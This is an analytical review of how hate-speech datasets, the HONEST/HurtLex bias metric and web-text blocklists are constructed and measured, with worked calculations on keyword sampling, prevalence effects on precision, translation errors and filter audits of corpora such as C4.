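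This study is strong evidence that tweets from the two groups are flagged at different rates, but weaker evidence that they are wrongly flagged at different rates, because nobody labelled the tweets it compared. Some of the extra flags could be correct, although Davidson and colleagues had expected more hate speech in the white-aligned tweets. Hatebase is also not the only cause, since the classifier trained on Wiegand and colleagues' sport-heavy tweets, which came from a different search, flagged 8.3% of Black-aligned tweets as sexist and 4.8% of white-aligned ones.

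### Pooling: letting many models choose

Random sampling avoids these biases, but it finds so little hate that most of the labelling effort goes on harmless posts. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, proposed a compromise called *pooling*, which developers of search engines have long used to build test collections:

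1. Collect a large random sample of tweets, without keywords.
2. Train five kinds of classifier on each of five existing hate-speech datasets, which gives 25 models.
3. Have every model score every tweet, and put a tweet in the pool if at least one model scores it above a threshold.
4. Draw tweets from the pool at random for people to label.

A lower threshold brings in more varied tweets but fewer hateful ones. After Rahman and colleagues discarded inconsistent answers, 4,725 tweets remained, of which 14.1% were hateful. For every 100 hateful tweets with a listed word, there were 14.6 hateful tweets without one. This number is zero for a dataset collected only with that list, and they calculated 10.4 for the Founta set.

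That last figure is hard to reconcile with Yin and Zubiaga's count of 86 hateful Founta tweets without a keyword for every 100 with one. Both teams took their words from Hatebase and the same list of swear words. They probably used different versions or matching options, and Rahman and colleagues' list seems to have been very broad, since it matched 64% of the harmless tweets in their test set. The share of hate that contains no listed word therefore depends as much on the list and the matching method as on the hate itself.

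Rahman and colleagues also trained new models on the pooled tweets. The best, based on BERT, found 65 of the 119 hateful test tweets with a listed word but only 4 of the 15 without one. They report this difference as a fall in F1 from 47.8 to 26.7. Recall is the fairer comparison, because hateful tweets were rarer among those without a listed word, and that alone lowers F1. With only 15 hateful tweets in that group, the difference in recall could just about be due to chance.

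Pooling finds only the kinds of hate that at least one model detects, and those models were trained on older datasets that researchers had mostly collected with search terms. It also can't measure how much hate lies outside the pool. Rahman and colleagues tried *active learning* to depend less on the older data. A model starts from a few examples, selects the tweets it scores as most likely to be hateful, and is trained on people's labels before selecting again. This method found about 80% of the hateful tweets after people had labelled half of all the tweets in the trial, but the trial only covered tweets already in the pool.

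### Two tests on random tweets

In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) compared selected and random tweets from a collection of 2.2 billion by users in Nigeria. They built their training data from a sample selected with 134 keywords for hate and for groups that are often its targets, and from tweets chosen through active learning. They then tested models on held-out training data, on the tweets that the models had scored highest, and on a random sample of 29,999 tweets.

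Only 49 of the random tweets (0.16%) were hateful, and 93.8% of those 49 contained none of the keywords, so the keywords would have found about 3 of them. Even with so few hateful tweets to measure from, the keywords' recall on Nigerian Twitter was almost certainly below 20%. In the keyword-selected sample, only 7.5% of the hateful tweets contained no keyword.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to much of the world. It uses 240,000 tweets from September 21, 2022, drawn in twelve random samples of 20,000. Eight samples each cover one language, including Arabic and Turkish, and four each cover a country where Twitter users write mainly in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States.

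Three annotators per sample practised on older datasets until their agreement (alpha) reached 0.7. Each then labelled all 20,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral under detailed guidelines, and the majority vote decided each tweet's label. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but most tweets are obviously harmless and therefore easy to agree on. On average 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

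The table shows the best average precision on each NaijaHate test, and the mean over all models and samples for HateDay.

| Test | Hateful share | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| NaijaHate: held-out training data | About 30% | 83% |
| NaijaHate: highest-scored tweets | 50% | 90% |
| NaijaHate: random tweets | 0.16% | 34% |
| HateDay: existing academic datasets | Varies | 40% |
| HateDay: constructed sentences (HateCheck) | About 69% in English | 87.2% |
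| HateDay: random tweets | 0.7% | 9.4% |

The false positives in HateDay included tweets that were offensive but not hateful, which made up an average of 32% of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample. Others quoted hate speech to question it, or differed from a hateful sentence by only a few letters. Many were replies that might be hateful, depending on the rest of the conversation. Attacks on political groups and on women or men were over-represented among the hateful tweets that the models ranked too low, as were tweets on which the annotators had disagreed.

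### How much of the gap comes from prevalence

Both papers conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate real-world performance. This is right as a warning to anyone who expects 83% on a live platform. It is much less clear that keyword selection made the models look more capable than they are, because average precision falls when hateful posts are rarer, even if a model is equally good at telling them from harmless ones.

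Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $r$ the share of hateful posts that a model flags and $f$ the share of harmless posts that it flags. Its precision $P$ satisfies

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}.$$

The last factor, $r/f$, describes the model's ability, while the one before it describes only the mix of posts. Suppose a model has a precision of 80% on a test set in which 30% of the posts are hateful, which makes $r/f$ about 9.3. If $r$ and $f$ stay the same, its precision falls to 6% at HateDay's prevalence of 0.7%.

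On NaijaHate's random tweets, the best model found 60% of the hateful ones by flagging 1% of all tweets, and 76% by flagging 10%. About 0.16% of the tweets were hateful, so precision when flagging 1% is $0.0016 \times 0.6 / 0.01$, or about 10%, even though the model flags only 0.9% of harmless tweets. If 30% of the tweets had been hateful, flagging the same 60% of hateful tweets and 0.9% of harmless ones would have given a precision of about 97%.

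Together, the two settings imply that the model's average precision at 30% prevalence is between about 70% and 95%. The 83% from the held-out data is within that range, so prevalence alone could explain the whole fall from 83% to 34%. The range is wide and is based on 49 hateful tweets. Random tweets could also contain harder examples of hate but easier harmless tweets, and this comparison would not reveal those two effects if they cancelled out.

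HateDay reports similar results. For most samples, the best model placed 70% to 90% of the hateful tweets in the top 10% of its ranking. If 0.7% of tweets are hateful and the top 10% contains 80% of them, precision is under 6%. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be 78% if 30% of the tweets were hateful.

A proper test would compare the datasets at equal prevalence. Researchers could keep all the hateful random tweets and discard harmless ones until the proportions match those of the selected set, or weight the tweets to the same effect. They could also compare the share of hateful posts a model finds when it flags a fixed share of harmless ones, such as 1%, since this measure doesn't depend on prevalence. The *NaijaHate* paper gives the rarity of hate as a possible reason for the gap, but neither paper reports either comparison.

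Even at equal prevalence, the remaining gap would reflect differences in topics, dates and definitions as well as the effect of the word lists. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to split a random sample into tweets with and without listed terms and compare a model's recall on the two groups. NaijaHate has only about three hateful tweets that contain a keyword, which is far too few for this comparison.

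Comparing models on the same random tweets avoids the prevalence problem and shows how much training data matters. In Tonneau and colleagues' Nigerian study, a language model trained on American hate-speech data had an average precision of 0.6% on the random tweets, compared with 22.5% for the same model trained on the NaijaHate data. One reason was that the Hausa for "How are you?" contains a word that looks like an antisemitic slur in English, so the first model rated tweets with this greeting as very hateful.

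Another experiment in that study provides the cleanest evidence against selection by keyword. Tonneau and colleagues trained models on either keyword-selected tweets or tweets found by active learning, keeping the number of tweets and the proportion of hate the same. Models trained on the active-learning tweets, where most hateful examples contained no keyword, consistently performed better on the random sample.

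In HateDay, some models also changed rank between tests. On the Spanish academic datasets, an openly available classifier beat Perspective by 73% to 51%, but on random Spanish tweets, Perspective beat the classifier by 34% to 8%. The classifier had probably been trained on some of the academic data, which combined all existing Spanish datasets. Lower prevalence of hate speech can also reorder models, because it gives more weight to each model's highest-scored tweets, but it is a less likely explanation for so large a swing.

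Tonneau and colleagues also found that models did better where the targets of hate in academic datasets resembled those on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.76. Across the twelve samples, the number of labelled examples available had no significant relation to performance. But the prevalence of hate also varies between samples, and India had both the most hate and the best average precision, 42.9%. The correlation may therefore partly reflect the effect of prevalence on average precision, which also affects the main result.

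### High scores on constructed sentences

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the short English sentences in *HateCheck*, the test set with the 87.2% average, instead of collecting posts by real users. They based its 29 tests on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", the counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

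Most sentences come from templates with a gap for one of seven group names, so each group appears equally often. Five annotators checked every sentence (the agreement between them was a kappa of 0.93), and the researchers removed the few unclear cases along with others from the same templates. The final set has 3,728 sentences, of which 2,563 (68.8%) are hateful.

A word list of slurs does badly on HateCheck. If slurs occur only in the tests designed for them, a list of all HateCheck's slurs would match 144 hateful sentences and 111 harmless ones, in which the slur is either reclaimed or used in another sense. The list would have a recall of 6% and a precision of 56%, which is lower than the precision of flagging sentences at random.

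The individual tests can expose weaknesses that an overall score hides. The 2020 version of Perspective recognised every direct threat and 99% of plain statements of hatred, but it was right on only 28% of reclaimed slurs, 16% of sentences that quote hate to condemn it, and 4% of negated statements such as "No [group] deserves to die". *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), the version for other languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs and slurs with a second meaning because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. This removes two of the tests that a model relying on words is most likely to fail.

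In the HateDay study, Perspective's average precision was 95.1% on the English HateCheck and 10.1% on random English tweets. These results are compatible because hateful text is much more common in HateCheck. A random scorer already gets about 69% there, while only 0.4% of the English tweets were hateful. By the formula above, a precision of 95% on HateCheck corresponds to about 3% among those tweets. HateCheck's hateful sentences are also mostly short and explicit, and they name their target. Röttger and colleagues left out humour, because people disagree about when it is hateful, and, for practical reasons, anything that depends on a conversation.

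The two tests also define hate differently. HateDay counts attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", and these made up 66% of the hate in its German sample. HateCheck labels "Death to all capitalists" non-hateful because it doesn't treat capitalists as a protected group. A model that followed HateCheck's definition perfectly would lose points on HateDay for every political attack it labelled non-hateful.

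### Newer models on random tweets

HateDay tested models that were available in August 2024. The only general-purpose language models it included were Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, both small at 8 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model about each tweet three times and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. With only four possible scores, thousands of tweets must have tied and could not be ranked precisely, which probably put these models at a disadvantage.

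Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, enlarged the collection to 540,000 tweets from the same day and also tested GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 found much of the hate, but only with very low precision. The best of the trained classifiers, mainly Perspective, also had no threshold at which precision and recall were both high. The result doesn't show what the best current systems could do, because GPT-5.1 was given no examples to learn from and stronger models have since appeared.

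Hateful tweets made up 0.29% of this collection on average, less than half of HateDay's figure. The annotators followed Twitter's policy at the time, whose narrower definition probably explains much of the difference. At this rate, a model that finds 80% of the hateful tweets must wrongly flag fewer than one in 400 harmless tweets to reach 50% precision. A few labelling errors also matter a lot when hate is this rare, as in the earlier worked example. If majority voting mislabelled one in 1,000 harmless tweets as hateful, about a third of the tweets labelled hateful would be harmless. Scoring a fourth annotator against the majority label would show how much of the models' poor precision comes from unclear cases.

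Current systems still score well on conventional benchmarks. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports average F1 scores on four of them of 77% to 81% for commercial moderation services and 81% for Llama 3.1 70B. Suppose a system has 80% precision and recall on a benchmark in which half the posts are hateful. It then flags 20% of the harmless posts. If it had the same error rates on Twitter, about 1% of its flags would be correct. Its precision there would probably be higher, because most harmless tweets are easier to recognise than the harmless posts in a benchmark, but measuring how much higher requires a random sample.

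A model with low precision can still be useful if people check what it flags. In the 2026 study, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best classifiers scored highest, so moderators who started at the top would find hate about 16 times faster than by reading at random. Tonneau and colleagues simulated this with tweets ranked by both score and early popularity, and estimated that preventing 80% of users' exposure to hate in English would cost about 1.3% of the platform's global revenue.

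## HONEST: scoring language models with a dictionary of hurtful words

Researchers also use word lists to score text that language models write. Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*, measured how often a model finishes a sentence about a woman or a man with a hurtful word. Their test has four steps:

1. Combine 15 templates, such as "X dreams of being a ___", with 14 male and 14 female terms for people. This gives 420 unfinished sentences in each of six languages: English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian and Spanish.
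2. Have the model complete each sentence in $K$ ways. BERT-type models return the $K$ most likely single words, while GPT-2 may return several words per completion.
3. Look up the words in HurtLex. A completion counts as hurtful if at least one of its words is on the list.
4. Divide the number of hurtful completions by the number of all completions.

If $T$ is the set of unfinished sentences and $C_K(t)$ the model's $K$ completions of sentence $t$, the score is

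$$\text{HONEST} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{c \in C_K(t)} \mathbf{1}_{\text{HurtLex}}(c)}{|T| \times K},$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{HurtLex}}(c)$ is 1 if completion $c$ contains a listed word and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the list contains "cow" and "politician" but not "doormat", and a model gives three completions for each of two sentences.

| Sentence | Completion | On the list | Insulting |
|---|---|---|---|
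| The woman is a ___ | teacher | No | No |
| | cow | Yes | Yes |
| | doormat | No | Yes |
| The man works as a ___ | driver | No | No |
| | politician | Yes | No |
| | nurse | No | No |

The score is 2/(2 × 3), or 33%. This equals the true share of insulting completions because the two errors cancel. But the list flags one completion as hurtful for each sex, when both insults are about the woman.

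The ranking of models can change with $K$. Among five English BERT-type models, RoBERTa-large had the second-highest score with $K = 1$ (2.62%) and the lowest with $K = 20$ (3.05%). With $K = 1$ there are only 420 completions, so 2.62% means 11 hurtful words, and a few more or fewer could change the ranking.

Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. English GPT-2 reportedly used words for male genitals in 19.5% of its completions about men and 17.4% of those about women, yet its score for all categories together is 13%. The BERT-type models used such words about 1% of the time. An everyday word with a second, sexual meaning could explain why GPT-2's rates are higher than those of the BERT-type models, but not why they exceed its own total.

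### From an Italian list to 53 languages

HurtLex is based on a list of more than 1,000 Italian words that Tullio De Mauro compiled for a parliamentary committee on intolerance and racism. De Mauro deliberately included neutral words that people can use as insults, such as "politico" (politician) and "cinese" (Chinese). The 17 categories therefore cover plants, animals, occupations, crimes and the seven deadly sins, as well as slurs.

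Bassignana and colleagues looked up the words in BabelNet, a database that links words with the same meaning across languages. For "finocchio", it gave a metro station in Rome, the vegetable fennel and an insult for a gay man. Annotators marked which senses were offensive, and a program collected words in 53 languages for the senses that were kept. The stricter version of HurtLex includes only offensive senses. The inclusive version adds negative senses and senses that people use as insults only figuratively, so it can list a word like "fennel" in languages where nobody uses it as an insult.

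The annotators found these distinctions difficult. Two experts agreed on 87.6% of 200 senses when choosing among three classes. After the researchers split the neutral class in two, another pair agreed on only 61%.

Bassignana and colleagues also searched for the listed words in 6,008 Italian tweets that other researchers had collected with keywords about immigrants and minorities. Words from the crime category appeared in 45% of the tweets and ethnic slurs in 7%. "Terrorism", "thief" and "stealing" were much less common in more hateful, aggressive or offensive tweets, so they were a poor sign of hate.

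Even the Italian version of HurtLex needed extensive revision. Tontodimamma, Fontanella and colleagues (2022), a team that included one of HurtLex's makers, dropped 2,140 terms and added 3,419 in *An Italian lexical resource for incivility detection in online discourses*. The dropped terms include the Italian words for "teenager", "academic" and "ideology", untranslated English words such as "wuss", and "gallus gallus domesticus", the scientific name of the chicken.

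### Errors in translation

Automatic translation also added errors. In *Measuring Gender Bias in West Slavic Language Models*, Martinková, Stańczak and Augenstein (2023) report that a native speaker accepted only 2,231 of the 3,015 Czech entries (74%) as correct Czech words. The speaker could accept slang, regional words and inflected forms, and did not have to judge whether a word was insulting, so the share of entries usable as insults is probably lower.

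*Multi-word Expressions for Abusive Speech Detection in Serbian* (Stanković, Jokić and colleagues, 2020) found that 34.5% of the 1,747 distinct Serbian entries were not valid Serbian words or phrases, and another 26.7% were in the wrong form. Some entries were literal translations that mean nothing in Serbian, such as one for "apple polishing", an English idiom for flattery.

A Greek team, Stamou, Alexiou and colleagues (2022), went further in *Cleansing and expanding the HURTLEX(EL) with a multidimensional categorization of offensive words* and judged whether the entries were offensive. They began with 3,114 entries and removed 384 foreign words, 298 extra forms of words already on the list, meaningless phrases such as "pudding head", and harmless words such as "mozzarella". Four annotators then judged the rest, and the team kept only the 737 words that all four considered offensive, 24%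 of the original list. A majority vote would have kept more. Of these 737 words, 289 are offensive only in some contexts, such as the Greek word for "plant", which can also mean "nerd".

These errors make scores from different languages impossible to compare directly. Let $h$ be the true share of hurtful completions, $r$ the share of them that the list catches, and $f$ the share of harmless completions that it wrongly flags. The score is then

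$$S = hr + (1-h)f.$$

Meaningless entries never match anything, so a list full of them has a low $r$. Real but harmless words such as "mozzarella" raise $f$. Suppose two models in different languages both produce 5% hurtful completions, and both lists wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If one list flags 80% of the hurtful completions and the other 40%, the scores are 4.95% and 2.95%. The first model looks much worse, although both produce hurtful completions at the same rate.

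Martinková and colleagues compared their results with Scandinavian ones despite the problems they had found in the list. Their highest score was 13.2%, for Czech sentences about men, and the highest Scandinavian score was 4.95%. They concluded that the West Slavic models perform up to twice as badly as the Scandinavian ones. Part of the gap could come from the models, but part could equally come from the lists, and the scores don't show how much each contributes.

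### A second opinion from Perspective

The Scandinavian scores come from *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models* (Touileb and Nozza, 2022), which tested nine Danish, Norwegian and Swedish models. Because a word lookup can miss subtle and implicit insults, Touileb and Nozza also scored the completed sentences with Perspective. Perspective didn't support Danish or Norwegian, so they machine-translated all the sentences into English.

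| Model | HONEST score, $K = 20$ | Sentences Perspective flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DanishBERT | 3.36% | 3.97% |
| SwedishBERT | 3.12% | 2.72% |
| SwedishMegatron | 2.91% | 2.73% |
| NorBERT | 2.58% | 3.97% |
| NB-BERT_Large | 2.44% | 3.65% |
| NorBERT2 | 1.59% | 3.60% |
| NB-BERT | 0.69% | 2.45% |
| SwedishBERT2 | 0.51% | 1.15% |
| DanishRoBERTa | 0.12% | 2.34% |

The two rankings have a correlation of about 0.7, but this depends entirely on the last three models in the table, which score lowest on both measures. Among the other six, the correlation is zero. SwedishBERT2 and DanishRoBERTa often returned punctuation, which can't match a list of insults, so their low scores are not evidence that they are safer.

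Perspective's results have weaknesses too. To check the translations, Touileb and Nozza compared Perspective's labels for SwedishBERT's sentences in Swedish and in English, and 96.84% were the same. This is weak evidence that the translations were reliable. Perspective rated only 2.72% of the model's translated sentences as toxic, so a scorer that never flagged anything in Swedish would have agreed about as often. Most of the differences came from correct translations. For example, Perspective labelled "The women worked as slaves" toxic in English but not in Swedish.

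### Who has relied on HONEST

The French government used HONEST to check LLaMandement, a language model that writes neutral summaries of proposed amendments to laws. In *LLaMandement*, Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues (2024) built the model by training Meta's LLaMA 13B on amendments and civil servants' summaries of them. To look for political bias, they had it continue sentence openings about political ideologies. The openings were in English because few French datasets for measuring bias were available. HONEST has its own French templates, but these are about women and men.

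Hurtful language appeared in 0.59% of LLaMandement's responses to right-wing openings and 0.21% of its responses to left-wing ones. For the original LLaMA 13B, the figures were 0.34% and 0.18%. Gesnouin and colleagues saw a minor political bias in LLaMandement but described its output as predominantly neutral.

These figures are weak evidence about the summaries. An accurate sentence about a political movement may contain "fascism" or "terrorism", and the Greek words for both are in HurtLex even after Stamou and colleagues' clean-up. LLaMandement is also meant to summarise French amendments, not continue English sentences. Ten experienced drafters rated its summaries for quality, not political bias, and gave them an average of 15.1 out of 20, compared with 16.5 for summaries by people. A more direct test of political bias would have compared its summaries of left-wing and right-wing amendments.

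Developers have also applied HONEST to completions much longer than BERT's single words. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) tested code-writing models on five completions of up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) for each sentence. Longer text is more likely to match the list by accident. If 0.5% of the words in harmless text are on the list, a one-word completion matches 0.5% of the time, while a 40-word completion matches $1 - 0.995^{40}$, or 18%, of the time. Scores are therefore comparable only between models that write completions of similar length. Nozza and colleagues had already suggested that GPT-2 scored higher than BERT because it produced more words.

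HONEST was still in use in 2025. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes it as a direct signal of potential harm but warns that it can miss hurtful expressions that are not in the list. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a Python package for measuring and reducing bias that includes HONEST. The package's function accepts any list, and the paper's example replaces HurtLex with six words, including "fool" and "idiot". Two HONEST scores may therefore be based on completely different lists.

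HONEST doesn't suit current chat models well, because they answer requests instead of finishing sentences. Given "The woman is known for ___", a chat model might explain why the sentence invites stereotypes and quote a few of them, and the quoted words would count as hurtful. No single test has replaced HONEST for these models. Evaluators can have a safety classifier such as Llama Guard, or another language model, judge the whole reply. These judges take context into account, but they can also make errors tied to particular words, as the earlier examples with "you" and reclaimed slurs show.

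### Comparing groups within one language

HONEST still has advantages. It takes very little computation, and the same completions always get the same score if the list doesn't change. Anyone can see which word caused a match. The Czech, Serbian and Greek checks were possible only because HurtLex is public.

HONEST is most defensible for comparing groups within one language. If $r$ and $f$ are the same for completions about women and men, the list's errors normally shrink the difference between the two scores without reversing it, as in Yue's study of news comments. Nozza and colleagues' clearest result is such a comparison. In all six languages, the BERT-type models used words related to prostitution far more often for women than for men, for example 5.5% against 1.1% in English. A few mistranslated entries are unlikely to produce such a large gap in every language.

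The argument fails when the list treats the groups differently. Nozza and colleagues acknowledge that the Italian list includes the masculine "buffone" (clown) and "cretino" (moron) but not the feminine "buffona" and "cretina". Across the languages, general derogatory words appeared in 12.3% of completions about men and 9.2% of those about women, a difference they attribute to omissions like these. They argue that their results therefore underestimate the problem. That is true of the total, but the omissions also make the difference between men and women in this category unreliable. Tontodimamma and colleagues' revised Italian list includes both forms.

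A comparison can also depend on what counts as hurtful. HurtLex matches "he is gay". Nozza and colleagues concede that this is not necessarily hurtful, but argue that a model shouldn't bring up sexual orientation unprompted. In Martinková and colleagues' study, the Czech and Slovak models had higher scores for men, largely because of words about violence, death and sickness. Completing "My son is ___" with "a murderer" is unpleasant, but it is a different problem from an insult based on sex.

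Implicit insults can also affect one group more than another. Touileb and Nozza's HurtLex counts were higher for men than for women in four of the nine models, while Perspective flagged more sentences about women in all nine. For NB-BERT_Large, sentences about men contained about 23% more HurtLex words on average, but Perspective flagged more than five times as many sentences about women. Perspective might have detected insults that contain no words from the list, or it might have flagged sentences because they mentioned women. Native speakers could find out by reading a few hundred of the completed sentences about each sex without seeing either score.

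## Blocklists for web text used to train language models

HONEST applies a word list to text that a language model has produced. Developers also use word lists, usually called blocklists in this role, to filter the text that a model learns from. The best-known example is the filtering of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which Colin Raffel and co-workers at Google built to train the language model T5. They started with pages that Common Crawl, a public web archive, collected in April 2019. They discarded text that did not look like natural English, such as lines without closing punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. To keep out offensive language, they also discarded every page that contained even one word from Shutterstock's list.

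The list was much better suited to its original job of filtering search suggestions, because users could still type a word like "sex" if the search box never suggested it. Dropping every page that contains "sex" from a corpus also removes advice on contraception and court rulings on sex discrimination. Shutterstock had invited anyone to add words to the list.

### What C4 lost

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) released versions of C4 with and without blocklist filtering.

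| | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| With the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
| Difference | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The blocklist removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. One likely reason is that a single match removes a page, so a long page has more chances to be removed by accident. If one word in 10,000 of harmless text is on the list, a 400-word page has a 4% chance of removal and a 4,000-word page has a 33% chance.

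Dodge and colleagues sorted a random 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, health, law or politics. The blocklist clearly removed much more than pornography, but the other 69% of removals weren't necessarily mistakes, since a cluster about politics can include hateful pages.

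The researchers also searched for 22 kinds of identity mention and compared how often each appeared on removed pages with how often it would by chance. Words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", were the most strongly associated with removal, ahead of words for race and ethnicity. The researchers then read a sample of 50 removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Most of the removals they read were therefore what C4's makers intended, but a substantial minority were not, including pages about same-sex marriage.

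The differences between dialects were larger. A statistical model trained on 60 million tweets assigned each page to the dialect of English it most resembled.

| Variety of English | Pages removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

Some of this gap may be circular. The blocklist removes every page containing the form of the n-word ending in "-a", and that word also makes a page more likely to be classified as African American English. In Davidson and colleagues' study, it was 15 times as common in Black-aligned tweets as in white-aligned ones. The rates also don't quite fit the totals, since 7.6% of all pages were removed but the two largest groups lost only 6.2% and 7.2%.

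The blocklist is not the main reason C4 contains so little African American English. Only 0.07% of C4's pages are in African American English. If the blocklist removed 42% of the pages in it that C4 would otherwise have included, the share without the blocklist would have been about 0.11%, and the corpus would still have been overwhelmingly white-aligned.

Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists to filter web text, arguing that models trained on the filtered text would work poorly for the people whose text was removed. That is plausible, but their audit compared corpora, not models trained on them. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues trained one small model on unfiltered text and another on text filtered with a different blocklist. The filtered model correctly predicted the last word of 46.2% of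 test passages, compared with 49.0% for the unfiltered one. The gap barely changed when they removed test passages containing listed words, so the filtered model was also worse at predicting text without those words.

### Seven filters on the same pages

C4's blocklist is one of several ways to remove harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English pages each, from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. They identified the people named on these pages and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

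Two of the filters were word lists: Shutterstock's, and a refined version of Hatebase, which has also supplied search terms for test sets. Three were toxicity classifiers: Perspective, profanity-check, and a FastText classifier that the makers of the Dolma corpus had used. The last two kept pages that resembled either Wikipedia or WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended. The table shows the share of mentions of people that each filter removed.

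| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Wikipedia quality | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| WebText quality | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

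Shutterstock's list removed far more text than Hatebase or any of the toxicity classifiers, even though a match here removed only the sentence, not the whole page. Shutterstock's most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude", while Hatebase's included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". Some of these matches were surely accidental. Dick is a man's name, and the study looked only at text that names people, while "married to" could appear in almost any biography.

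All five filters aimed at harmful text removed mentions of women at the highest rate. The difference is negligible for Perspective, at about five mentions of Western women per sample, but large for Shutterstock's list and the other two classifiers. Part of the difference is due to subject matter. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, though it was not among the five most common before filtering. Someone who wants a corpus without pornography would accept that loss, but the filtered corpus still contains proportionally fewer mentions of women.

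### When one filter judges another

The three classifiers flagged different sets of sentences as harmful. FastText flagged 2,649, profanity-check 2,155 and Perspective 459. The overlaps that Stranisci and Hardmeier report are enough to calculate the score each classifier would get if another's labels were treated as correct.

| Filter being scored | Filter treated as correct | Precision | Recall |
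|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | profanity-check | 36% | 44% |
| FastText | Perspective | 13% | 77% |
| profanity-check | FastText | 44% | 36% |
| profanity-check | Perspective | 19% | 90% |

FastText's measured recall is 44% with one judge and 77% with the other, although its decisions are the same, and neither figure is its real recall.

The same difficulty affects the results for quality filters. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those flagged by a word list or toxicity classifier. (The 90.5% comes from the paper's table; its text gives 93.5%.) The WebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore raised the proportion of flagged text. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that quality filtering is no substitute for a safety check. But a history of slavery or a biography containing "married to" can be flagged even though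 it resembles Wikipedia and should be kept. The survival rates count such pages as harmful text that the filters failed to remove.

*Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, a 2025 report, describes searching already filtered web text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German for terms from Weaponized Word. Such a search can locate passages for people to check, but the number of matches is a poor measure of how well the earlier filter worked, for the same reasons that a word list makes a poor ground truth.

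Ngo and colleagues' study shows that two automatic methods can differ widely in which pages they flag. Their method takes the beginning of a page, adds a hateful sentence after it, and uses a language model to calculate how likely that sentence is to follow. Pages that make the sentence likely are candidates for removal. Eleven of their colleagues labelled a sample and found 9.4% of the candidates harmful, compared with 0.7% of the other pages. The method was far better than chance at finding harmful pages, although 83% of its candidates were harmless. Perspective gave most of the removed pages low toxicity scores, so scoring the method against Perspective would have hidden much of what it found. Ngo and colleagues nevertheless relied on Perspective to show that models trained on the filtered text produced less toxic output.

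### Weighing removal against keeping

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) added human judgements. It audited four filters: the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's FastText classifier, and HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It also audited three guardrail models, which check what people ask a chatbot and what it answers: Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. Chance and Chang found that guardrail models also over-flag reclaimed slurs.

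Two linguistics students each read 500 sentences from Common Crawl. They decided whether to remove each sentence, and could describe the possible harm of keeping it and of removing it. The researchers grouped these comments by subject. The table gives the number of sentences for the main reasons.

| Subject | Reason to remove | Sentences | Reason to keep | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as goods | 41 | Keeps sex workers visible | 22 |
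| Race | Objectifies people by race | 32 | Represents the group | 37 |
| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Expresses a political view | 54 |
| Risk | Invites risky behaviour | 35 | Gives practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Hate speech or discrimination | 14 | First-person testimony | 16 |

The students did not always treat similar sentences the same way. They judged some advertisements for sexual services degrading, but one student worried that removing another such advertisement would leave sex workers unrepresented. Hate speech was one of the rarer reasons for removal, so a filter that removed only hate speech would have left most of what the students objected to.

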